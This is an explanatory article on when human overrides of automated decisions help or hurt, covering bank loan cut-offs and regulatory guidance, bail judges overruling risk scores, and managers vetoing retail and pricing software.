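# Human override of automated decisions and the performance of governance controls

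## Automated decisions, governance controls and overrides

An automated decision is a decision, recommendation or score that software produces in place of a person. Banks use such software to screen loan applications, employers to sort job candidates and insurers to price policies. Some of it applies fixed rules written by people, and some applies a model fitted to past cases. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a governance guide for organisations, extends the term to systems that automate only an intermediate step.

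Automated decision systems make mistakes, so organisations put governance controls around them. A governance control is any rule, check, block, review or record meant to prevent, detect or correct bad automated decisions. Many controls let a member of staff make the final decision, and that person can override the system by replacing its decision or by carrying on despite a warning. An override can correct the system's mistake or introduce a mistake where the system was right. Whether the power to override improves results depends on how often each of these happens and how much good or harm it does.

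### A bank's loan desk

Caetano and colleagues use a bank as their worked example. The bank gives a machine-learning algorithm the transaction records of past customers, including both those who repaid their loans and those who did not. The algorithm finds patterns associated with repayment and produces a model that estimates a new applicant's probability of repayment from their records. The bank decides whether to lend based on that estimate.

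American card lenders have long used credit scores in a similar way. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the practice in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter for its examiners dated March 2007. The central device is the cut-off score. The bank lends to applicants who score at or above it and declines those who score below it. Managers choose the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra bad loans. Some banks also send every applicant within a certain band of scores to a person for review.

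Without automation, front-line staff follow management's rules and use discretion where the rules are unclear or don't cover a case. A risk and compliance team checks their work, and internal auditors check both groups. Caetano and colleagues argue that a fully automated front line loses this discretion, because the software follows the objective its developers encoded even when most people would call the result wrong. Allowing people to override the software restores some of that discretion.

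Controls on the bank's system come in three kinds:

- A preventive control acts before the harm, for example by withholding the money until someone has verified the applicant's identity.
- A detective control finds bad decisions afterwards, as a monthly report on loans below the cut-off would.
- A corrective control repairs the damage, for instance by reopening applications that the software declined because of a data error.

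The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit body, emphasizes prevention in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) for federal agencies.

A preventive control can be hard or soft. A hard block stops an action, and the user cannot overrule it. For example, a bank's system may refuse to release money without a verified identity. A soft block warns or pauses the user, who may then proceed, so its effectiveness depends on the user's judgement.

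### Overruling, dismissing and letting a mistake through

An underwriter overrides the software if, for example, it declines a self-employed applicant and the underwriter, who has seen her signed contract for next year's work, approves the loan. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the same manual, uses the term "low-side override" for approving someone below the cut-off. A "high-side override" is the refusal of someone the system would have approved.

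Dismissing a control's warning differs from overriding an automated decision, though the two look similar on a screen. For example, an underwriter is about to release a loan when a fraud check reports that the applicant's address does not match the records, and the underwriter clicks "proceed". The warning concerned the underwriter's own action, and dismissing it weakens a safeguard, whereas the underwriter in the self-employed applicant's case was acting as a safeguard.

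Staff can also fail to override a decision when they should. For example, the software approves an applicant whose stated income has an obvious extra zero, and the underwriter opens the file and signs it. The override rate, the share of the system's decisions or warnings that staff overrule, does not count such failures.

One common cause of such sign-offs is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced ones.

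Some wrong sign-offs have causes other than automation bias. The EDPS also describes operators who do not override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. An underwriter in that position may have checked the file carefully and spotted the error, so training in how to spot errors would not help.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a system's output after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do. An underwriter who has watched one approved borrower default may start to refuse similar applicants whom the software rates correctly. This adds errors to cases the system got right, whereas automation bias leaves the system's own errors uncorrected. A manager who tells staff to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

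### When an override pays

An override of a yes/no decision cannot be partly right. If an underwriter adjusts the size of a loan, the new figure may be an improvement even when it is not ideal. If the underwriter can only approve or decline the loan, an override either corrects a wrong decision or reverses a correct one.

Let p be the share of overrides that fall on system errors. Let c1 be the amount that each corrected error saves, and c2 the amount that each spoiled decision costs. The average gain per override is then

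p·c1 − (1 − p)·c2

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(c1 + c2) − c2, which is above zero only when p exceeds the break-even point, c2/(c1 + c2). If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the break-even point is one half, so staff must be right in more than half of their overrides for the organisation to gain.

Take 1,000 applications on which the software makes 150 errors, and let staff override 200 of its decisions, with equal costs.

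| How staff choose the 200 overrides | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides at all | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| At random (right 15% of the time) | 30 | 170 | 290 |
| Right 45% of the time | 90 | 110 | 170 |
| Right 60% of the time | 120 | 80 | 110 |

In the 45% row, staff find errors at three times the rate of chance, so they plainly know something about lending. But because 850 of the 1,000 decisions were right to begin with, more than half of their overrides still change a correct decision, and the bank ends up with 20 more errors than if they had left the software alone. Improving the software makes it harder for staff to override correctly. If it made only 50 errors, staff with the same threefold advantage over chance would be right in 15% of their overrides.

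The number of overrides also limits the share that can be correct. If there are 150 errors to find, a reviewer who makes 200 overrides can be right in at most 75% of them.

In lending, the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same, so a single figure for "override accuracy" can hide whether overrides make or lose money. Suppose a good loan earns the bank $1,000 and a bad one loses it $9,000. Underwriters who approve declined applicants must be right 90% of the time for the bank to break even, but those who refuse approved applicants need to be right only 10% of the time. Staff who are right 45% of the time would lose the bank an average of $4,500 on each such approval and save it $3,500 on each such refusal.

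The 90% is also the probability of repayment at which a loan breaks even, so a bank that cared only about these two sums would set its cut-off there. Every declined applicant has an estimated probability below that cut-off, so an underwriter with no more information than the model has no grounds for approving any of them. Private information can justify an override. This means facts about a case that are available to the underwriter but not to the system, such as the signed contract.

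The FDIC's examiners sort overrides along roughly these lines. An informational override is based on a fact that the scoring process left out. A policy override follows management's special rule for certain types of application. An intuitional override relies on judgement instead of the score. Distinguishing between these types can help a bank reduce errors. Suppose the 200 overrides in the 60% row were 100 informational ones, right 90% of the time, and 100 intuitional ones, right 30% of the time. If the bank allowed only the informational ones, errors would fall from 110 to 70.

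The rule about private information has an exception when the model's probabilities are wrong. In an FDIC example, a chart shows that 1 in 20 customers at a certain score turns out bad, but the bank using it finds 5 in 20. With the loan values above, refusing those customers is a mistake if the chart is right, because 5% is below the 10% break-even point, but saves money if the bank's own experience is right, because 25% is above it. An underwriter could therefore help by refusing all of them without knowing anything else about them, although recalibrating the model would achieve the same result more cheaply.

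### What an override rate can tell

None of this helps a bank that does not know its p, which is harder to measure than the override rate. If an underwriter approves an applicant the model declined, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. If the underwriter refuses an applicant the model approved, there is no loan, so the bank cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid. Builders of credit models lack the same information about everyone the bank rejects, so they make assumptions about how those people would have behaved, a procedure called "reject inference". The same problem arises in courts where judges can overrule a risk score.

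The override rate is easy to calculate. FDIC examiners look at three versions: all overrides as a share of applicants, refusals above the cut-off as a share of applicants above it, and approvals below the cut-off as a share of applicants below it. The last two rates are more useful because the two break-even points can be far apart.

The FDIC tells its examiners that "a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score," though it accepts a temporary rise while staff learn to trust a new system. It also lists very few or no exceptions as a possible warning sign, since the lending policy may be too vague for any loan to break it. A low rate may therefore mean that the software is good, that staff are not checking, or that the rules are too loose to produce exceptions.

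Successful overrides can also point to a problem with the model. US guidance on model risk, which two other bank regulators issued in 2011 and the FDIC later adopted, covered any case where expert users had "ignored, altered, or reversed" a model's output. The FDIC (2024) version called for banks to analyse the reasons for overrides and track their results. If overrides kept improving the results, the model likely needed revision. This fits the arithmetic, since a p that stays high means that staff have information the model ought to have. A bank that can add that information to the model no longer has to rely on someone noticing it each time.

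That guidance is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew it in a bulletin titled *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin that had named "excessive overrides" among the misuses of credit scoring. The replacement, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative AI, agentic AI or software that only applies fixed rules. Its section on validation and monitoring does not mention overrides. The older reasoning still holds, but a US bank that ignores it is not breaching current guidance.

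Lenders are also accountable for who benefits from overrides. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says that overrides widen access to credit but warns that their nature and use could result in unlawful discrimination. An underwriter who listens to only some applicants may help everyone who receives an override and still treat applicants as a group unfairly. The break-even formula would not capture this unfairness because it includes only gains and costs.

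### How much of a control survives its users

If a fraud check flags a share d of the bad loans that reach it, and staff dismiss a share o of those correct flags, the check stops a share d(1 − o) of the bad loans. For example, if the check flags 95% of bad loans and staff dismiss 30% of those flags, it stops 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%, of the bad loans.

Out of 1,000 bad loans, the check flags 950 and misses 50. Staff approve 285 of the flagged loans anyway, so the bank issues 335 bad loans, about 85% of which had been correctly flagged. Better detection would do little for this bank. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would increase the share of bad loans stopped from 66.5% to 69.3%, whereas cutting the share of warnings that staff dismiss from 30% to 20% would increase it to 76%.

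The share o covers only correct flags, but a bank's log usually shows the share of all warnings that staff dismiss. If most warnings are false alarms, staff could dismiss 80% of all warnings and still stop every bad loan the check catches, or dismiss the same share and let most of those loans through. To find out which happened, someone has to review the dismissed cases one by one.

A hard block sets o to zero and delivers the full 95%. It also stops every good loan that the check flags by mistake, and nobody can release those loans. Whether the block is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms there are and how much each one costs, which is the break-even question again.

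A control's design effectiveness is whether it would meet its aim if everyone operated it as written, and its operating effectiveness is whether it meets that aim as people actually operate it over time. If the bank wants to stop 90% of bad loans, and its written procedure tells staff to dismiss a flag only when it is false, the fraud check is effective in design, at 95%, but not in operation, at 66.5%.

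Financial auditors make the same distinction and accept different evidence for each side. Open Exam Prep's *Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for audit candidates, lists policies and system settings as evidence of design, and logs, exception reports and samples of real approvals as evidence of operation. Following one transaction from start to finish can show that a control exists and makes sense, but not that it worked all year. Similarly, a scenario-based test, which puts constructed cases through a control, can give a good estimate of d before launch, but o depends on what staff do with real warnings when they are busy.

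## Bail judges who overrule a risk score

A court that jails a defendant before trial never learns how that person would have behaved if released, but economists have estimated whether bail judges do better or worse than an algorithm when they overrule it.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge can release the defendant until trial, with or without conditions, require money as security for release (money bail), or order detention. A defendant who is released may miss court or commit a crime, but one who is kept in jail may lose their job before any court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

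*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. It estimated that 90% of the judges got worse results than the algorithm would have achieved alone, and 10% got better ones. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same figures.

### The score and the law

The city was one of the first in the country to give judges a risk score for each defendant. The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, when the city used one of the latest versions of the score.

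The algorithm is a simple points system based on facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest, past convictions, pending charges and probation status. One total predicts whether the defendant will fail to appear in court, and another predicts whether the police will arrest them for a new crime before the case ends. Angelova and colleagues call either event pretrial misconduct. Judges see each total as a score from 1 to 6. The algorithm recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, as it is in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

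In bail decisions, judges may legally consider facts about the defendant and the case only where they bear on the risk of misconduct. Judges may not use bail to punish someone or to express a view about guilt. This narrow aim makes bail decisions easier to evaluate than most. A sentencing judge may also consider retribution and deterrence, so a high rate of reoffending would not prove that the judge had made a mistake.

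Judges also see information that the algorithm does not use. The report they receive lists the defendant's race, sex and address, describes the charges in detail, and may include notes from a court officer about mental illness or a threat to a victim. Judges generally use the report to decide before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes and takes place by video.

A judge can override the algorithm's recommendation for any reason, and these judges did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The algorithm still influenced them, since release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

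### Filling in the missing outcomes

Judges differ in how many people they release as well as in whom they choose. A judge who releases 95% of defendants may see more misconduct than one who releases 75% simply because she accepts more risk. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. They move the algorithm's cut-off until it would release the same share of defendants as the judge, and then ask which group of released people has the lower misconduct rate. In symbols, the difference for judge j is

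Δ = M(j) − A(r)

where r is the share of defendants the judge releases, M(j) is the misconduct rate among those people, and A(r) is the rate there would have been if the court had released the same share in order of risk score, lowest first. If the judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does and only prefers a different number of releases, Δ is zero. A positive Δ means that the judge's choice of people made things worse.

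Court records give M(j) directly but not A(r), because judges jailed some of the people with low scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions. Released defendants are an unreliable guide to how jailed defendants with the same score would have behaved, because a judge may have jailed someone over a fact that the score leaves out.

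Without an estimate of how many jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% (if all of them would have) to 98% (if none would have).

The way around it is that the court assigns judges almost at random. About 60 judges rotate through a court that runs day and night, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get one judge or another largely by chance. After adjusting for the shift and the period, the researchers can treat the judges as having seen the same mix of people. They then proceed as follows:

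1. They take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off. For each judge, they calculate the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. They plot the 62 judges on a graph and fit a straight line through the points. Where the line reaches a release rate of 100%, no outcomes are missing, so its height there estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group.
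3. They repeat this for nine cut-offs and join the results. The estimated misconduct rate is 11.5% if the court releases the 69% of defendants with the lowest scores, 13.8% if it releases the lowest 84.5%, and 14.7% if it releases everyone.
4. They compare each judge with the joined-up line. For example, a judge who released 84.5% of defendants and saw 17% of them commit misconduct would be 3.2 points worse than the algorithm.
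5. They correct for luck. A judge with few cases can land on the wrong side of the line by chance, so the researchers use a statistical model to estimate how many judges are truly on each side.

The second step works because the judges differ so much in leniency. Their release rates range from just above 70% to over 95%. Yet people released by lenient judges commit misconduct no more often than people released by strict ones, so the extra defendants whom strict judges jail cannot be especially risky.

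### Worse than the algorithm, and often worse than chance

At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm's ranking instead would prevent about 300 offences a year without jailing more people.

An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than a court would by picking the people to release at random. Random selection would give a misconduct rate of 14.7% among those released, however many there were, because they would be a fair sample of all defendants.

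Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 828, and 15.9% of those, or about 132 people, committed misconduct. If the court had released all 1,000, an estimated 147 would have committed misconduct. So only about 15 of the 172 people in jail would have done so, which is 9%, compared with 16% of the people released. On these figures, the judges did worse than a lottery would have, because the people they jailed were safer on average than the people they released.

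By the same arithmetic, releasing everyone would raise the number of people committing misconduct from 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants. Angelova and colleagues point out that it would also produce a lower misconduct rate than the judges achieve, but that rate is measured only among released people. The comparison of skill does not settle whether freeing 172 more people is worth 15 more cases of misconduct, which is a question about values.

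Judges also differed widely around this average. To test whether the differences were just luck, the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Each additional point above the algorithm in a judge's first-half results predicted, on average, 0.69 additional points in the second half. Some judges therefore seem to have a fairly stable skill at overriding that others lack.

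### What the better judges do differently

Angelova and colleagues classified 19 judges as "high-skill" and 43 as "low-skill". The high-skill group makes up more than 10% of the judges because it includes everyone with less than a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm. As a group, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill judges had rates 3.5 points above.

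Judges' skill had no statistically significant relationship with experience, sex, race, party, a law degree or past work as a prosecutor. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that estimate is imprecise, and police work was one of eight traits tested. Judges in the high-skill group overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not have identified its better judges from override rates.

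The two groups also used the facts in the score in similar ways. Both released similar shares of defendants at each risk level and gave extra weight to the same facts. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the score alone would imply.

The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the information in the score, then estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the judges had always followed those predictions. For both groups, the estimated rate was slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' real decisions were 1.7 points better than the predicted ones, and the low-skill judges' were 2.8 points worse. Information outside the score appears to have helped the high-skill judges and misled the low-skill judges.

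Some of the errors can be traced to how judges weighed facts in the reports. Low-skill judges were about 9 points less likely to release defendants with an out-of-state address than similar defendants without one, although such an address does little to predict misconduct. The gap for high-skill judges was about 3 points. High-skill judges also gave more weight to charges of violence against an adult, which do predict misconduct. But when the researchers added the facts from the reports to the model of the low-skill judges' habits, it explained only about 1 of their 3.5 points. Since judges mostly decide from the report, much of the rest may come from the same judge treating similar reports differently on different days.

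Judges can be inconsistent because of the case they have just heard. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge hearing that case was usually not the one who had released the person, and such crimes are rare, so the event was little evidence of the next defendant's risk. Yet release rates fell by an average of 5.4 points over the next four shifts before returning to normal. The drop came from the low-skill judges and was about 12 points in the second shift after the case, according to a graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Most of the drop affected non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points, compared with less than 1 point for white defendants. The misconduct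 rate among released people barely changed, so there is no sign that the extra detentions caught riskier people.

The groups also set different conditions. Low-skill judges were 10 percentage points more likely to demand money, which requires a guess about what the defendant can afford. High-skill judges more often required supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with the victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and finances and less on race and sex.

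If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set for release rather than from better predictions about whom to release. The study treats each decision as either release or detention, so it cannot separate these two effects. A court that wanted to copy these judges might do well to adopt their release conditions too.

### How firm the 90% is

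The estimate depends on extending a line to a 100% release rate, where there are few or no judges. If lenient judges are also more skilled, the line will be too low at that point, and the algorithm will look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues report that high-skill judges are spread evenly across release rates, which is reassuring, though they measured skill with the same line.

They also reran the analysis in many ways. The table gives some of the results.

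| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 90% | 69% |
| Line fitted mostly to the most lenient judges | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Failure to appear only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrests for violent crime only | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants facing felony charges only | 78% | 14% |
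| Non-white defendants only | 80% | 44% |

The comparison with the algorithm is fairly stable, since at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in every version of the analysis. The comparison with a lottery is much weaker. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery ranges from 14% to 92% across versions, and the main estimate of 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

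The lottery result is fragile because a small error in the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants greatly changes the implied rate for those jailed. The estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct has a standard error of 1 point. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, at 16.7%, about 35 of the 172 jailed defendants in the earlier example would have committed misconduct instead of 15. That is 20%, which would mean the judges were jailing the riskier people. The second row of the table uses a rate of 13.5% for all defendants, which implies that only about 2% of those jailed would have committed misconduct. This is hard to believe, because the algorithm had recommended detaining about two in five of them, so the 92% in that row is poor support for the lottery claim.

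Before correcting for luck, 76% of the judges had misconduct rates above the algorithm's. The correction raises this to 90% because the average judge is clearly worse than the algorithm, so under the model, many of the apparently good results are due to chance. A second correction method gives 92%. Both methods are standard, but they estimate the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm without identifying which ones do.

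Judges may also have aims other than preventing misconduct, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. A judge might knowingly release a riskier defendant who has a job and children, and this would look like poor prediction in the data. The law forbids this, but judges may do it anyway. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they weighted misconduct by its cost to society, and when they separated defendants by race, age and education. They also checked whether the low-skill judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about two-thirds of judges had larger racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, and more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps. These checks make it unlikely that other aims explain the whole result, but they cannot rule out that some judges consider each defendant's family.

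Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police watch people with long records more closely, a score built from those records will predict arrests better than it predicts crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that failure to appear is a more reliable outcome because it depends less on policing. On that measure, most of the judges still do worse than the algorithm, but only 20% do worse than a lottery. Most of these judges could probably predict to some extent who would miss court, but less accurately than a simple points system.

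### Other courts and other algorithms

In an unusual arrangement, the city's judges typically decided without speaking to the defendant or hearing from the lawyers, so they had less private information than judges in a fuller hearing would. The city had also built and updated its score using data on its own defendants. A score from elsewhere might be less accurate and leave judges more errors to correct.

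The wider evidence in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review is mixed, but some of it agrees with the city's results. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues compared other bail judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning model. They estimated that using the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained only to imitate the judges also did better than they did, much as the low-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than they would have by following their own habits consistently.

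Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Letting a model make the decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but letting it make all the decisions did so only under some views about how to weigh jailing against crime. The 20% is a minimum, so it is consistent with the 90%, but the difference shows how much of a large estimate can depend on assumptions about judges' aims.

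The sharpest conflict comes from the first randomised trial of a risk score in real courtrooms, which Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed in 2025. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine factors, in some of the 1,891 cases but not in others. When they saw the score, judges followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made no fewer mistakes than without it. The recommendations alone were wrong more often than judges alone, and they called for unnecessary cash bail more often.

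The two studies may conflict partly because they evaluate algorithms differently. Angelova and colleagues move the cut-off to match each judge's leniency, so they test only how well the score ranks people. Comparing judges with an algorithm's actual recommendations also tests where its designers set the cut-off. A score that ranks people well but has a harsh cut-off would do well on the first test and badly on the second. The algorithm's advantage in the mid-Atlantic city is therefore in how it ranks people at the judges' release rates, which does not show that a court should adopt every recommendation as it stands.

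The scores also differ, and the review concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on what courts do. It found little evidence of automation bias among judges. Stevenson and Doleac studied a score used in sentencing in Virginia and found that its influence on judges decreased over time.

These results don't give a court a simple rule about overrides. By the break-even test, most of the mid-Atlantic judges should lose the power to override and a few should keep it, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to sort them reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts matter, giving them regular feedback on the people they released, and adding to the algorithm the facts that the best judges use. They did not test any of these remedies.

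### What a mistake costs the judge

Judges also respond to how a mistake will affect them personally. People can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but no one can know that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who worries about blame therefore has a reason to be harsh even with a low-risk defendant.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a change in Kentucky that makes this motive easier to see. The state's algorithm scored each defendant from 0 to 24, and court officers told judges whether the score was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against requiring money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated. About 90% of cases fell into these two groups, but before the law judges had granted release without money bail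 in only 32% of all cases.

Albright's model of the judge's choice can be written simply. Let q be the chance that a defendant who gets money bail stays in jail, and D the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Let m be the chance that a defendant released without money bail commits misconduct, and L the blame the judge then faces. The judge requires money when

q·D < m·L

Suppose q is 0.5, D is 2, m is 0.2 and L is 10. The left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the judge requires money bail. Now suppose a recommendation to be lenient lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, and L drops to 4. The right side becomes 0.8, so the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the defendant's risk has not changed.

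Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the Kentucky law changed, using high-risk cases, which received no recommendation, as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk cases. Judges could already learn the risk level before the change, which suggests that the recommendations affected decisions for reasons beyond the information they carried.

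Some of that increase could have come from a second change in the law, which required judges to consider the risk level when doing so had been optional. Albright estimated that judges were already using the level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Such releases rose by about 15 percentage points among people facing minor charges with no risk factors, for whom judges could hardly have learned anything new from the risk level.

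The recommendation changed many decisions even though judges could override it by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Blame is a plausible explanation, but Albright did not measure it directly. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted and felt that they ought to follow it.

Fear of blame could also explain the mid-Atlantic judges' reaction to violent cases. Angelova and colleagues treat the reaction as a mental error, in which a vivid event distorts a judge's sense of risk. Albright notes that a violent crime could also increase public scrutiny of lenient judges, who would then have more to lose by releasing a defendant even if their view of the risk stayed the same. Training in risk assessment might help with the mental error but would do little about the scrutiny.

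*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tests the effect of scrutiny on bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The blame account predicts this, because a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain has nobody to share the blame with if it goes wrong. Misconduct rates changed little, even though the judges were overriding the algorithm less often.

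## Managers who overrule software in retail and hiring

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a test in which an American retailer of car spare parts accepted managers' overrides in some shops and ignored the same overrides in others. Overrides cut profit by 5.77% on average, but they raised it for products that were new to the market.

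### Vetoes at a car-parts retailer

A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model. Drivers who need a part to get back on the road won't wait for an order, so a store loses the sale if it doesn't have the part in stock. Most parts sell slowly, and a typical auto parts store turns over its stock only about once a year. Profit depends on predicting which parts each store will need.

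The retailer's software used local car registrations, weather and past sales to predict demand for each product in each store, then flagged weak products for removal. Buyers, who decide what the stores stock, could veto a removal. They did so more than half the time, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account of the research from George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches.

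In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' vetoes in some stores and ignored them in a randomly chosen group of others. Stores that followed the vetoes made 5.77% less profit than stores that followed the software.

The vetoes raised profit by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which were new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which together made up the vast majority of the range. If growth-stage products brought in 10% of profit, for example, the vetoes on them would have added 2.3% to the total, and a loss of about 9% on everything else would be enough to produce the overall fall.

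Kesavan and Kushwaha think the software did badly on new parts because it had no sales history for them, whereas buyers had private information from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers learn early which parts are selling. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers discuss this constantly. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied only whether the vetoes took effect, so it doesn't show why some vetoes were good.

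The experiment randomly assigned stores to follow or ignore the buyers' vetoes, so the two groups of stores should have had similar customers and products on average, and the same buyers were responsible for both. Comparing buyers who often veto the software with buyers who rarely do would have been less informative. If the frequent vetoers had lower profits, they might have worse judgement, or they might look after products whose sales are harder to predict, and statistical adjustments can remove only the differences that someone has recorded. The experiment also provided the kind of outcome that is missing for jailed defendants, because it included results from stores that followed the software's decisions despite the vetoes.

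### Discounts at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that used the same method to study people who supervise a pricing algorithm at the fashion retailer Zalando. Three of the paper's four authors work for the company.

Each week, the algorithm sets a discount between 0% and 70% for every product in every country to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that discount. They can only lower the price, and their discount is the same in every country. At the time of the study, their changes affected about 7% of daily prices and accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

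Both experiments blocked the managers' changes for randomly chosen groups of similar products. Keeping close substitutes together reduced the risk that shoppers would distort the results by switching between products in the blocked and comparison groups.

The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit commercial risk, it included only those of the managers' price changes that looked unpromising. The researchers used the company's forecasts to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, ranked the changes by the difference and took the bottom half. The managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not adjust to it. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all changes.

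The table shows what blocking did to the products whose prices managers had tried to change.

| Effect of blocking managers' changes | Unpromising changes only | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No statistically significant change |

The direction of the effect is clear, but the 237% makes it look larger than it was. The figure is the change in profit relative to what the products would otherwise have earned. That baseline was positive for one half of the sample and negative for the other, so the total was probably small, which would make the percentage large.

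In the second experiment, good and bad overrides had different effects that the average did not show. When the researchers split the overrides by predicted margin, blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to increase it, though that increase was not statistically significant.

Huelden and colleagues attribute much of the harm from overrides to managers applying the same discount across countries. A discount that suits a country with a warm autumn also applies in a colder one, where the same coats might have sold for more. In both experiments, prices varied more between countries when managers' changes were blocked. They think the good overrides draw on knowledge of fashion trends that the algorithm cannot track.

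Good overrides may also get around limits placed on the algorithm. Zalando restricts how far the algorithm can move a price in one week, because a large change based on an uncertain forecast could be costly. A manager can make a larger change, which helps explain how the manager's price can sometimes do better than the algorithm's in the company's own forecast.

The experiments may overstate the long-run gain from blocking managers, because two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. If a product sells 65% less, the retailer still has the unsold stock and may have to discount it more heavily later in the season.

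### Hiring against a job test

Employers who use a test to rank applicants must also decide how much discretion to give recruiters. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). Recruiters saw the rating but could hire any applicant.

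The main outcome was how long the new employees stayed. Half left within 99 days, although the firms had paid for training that could take several weeks. Because locations adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. They estimated that the test lengthened stays by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

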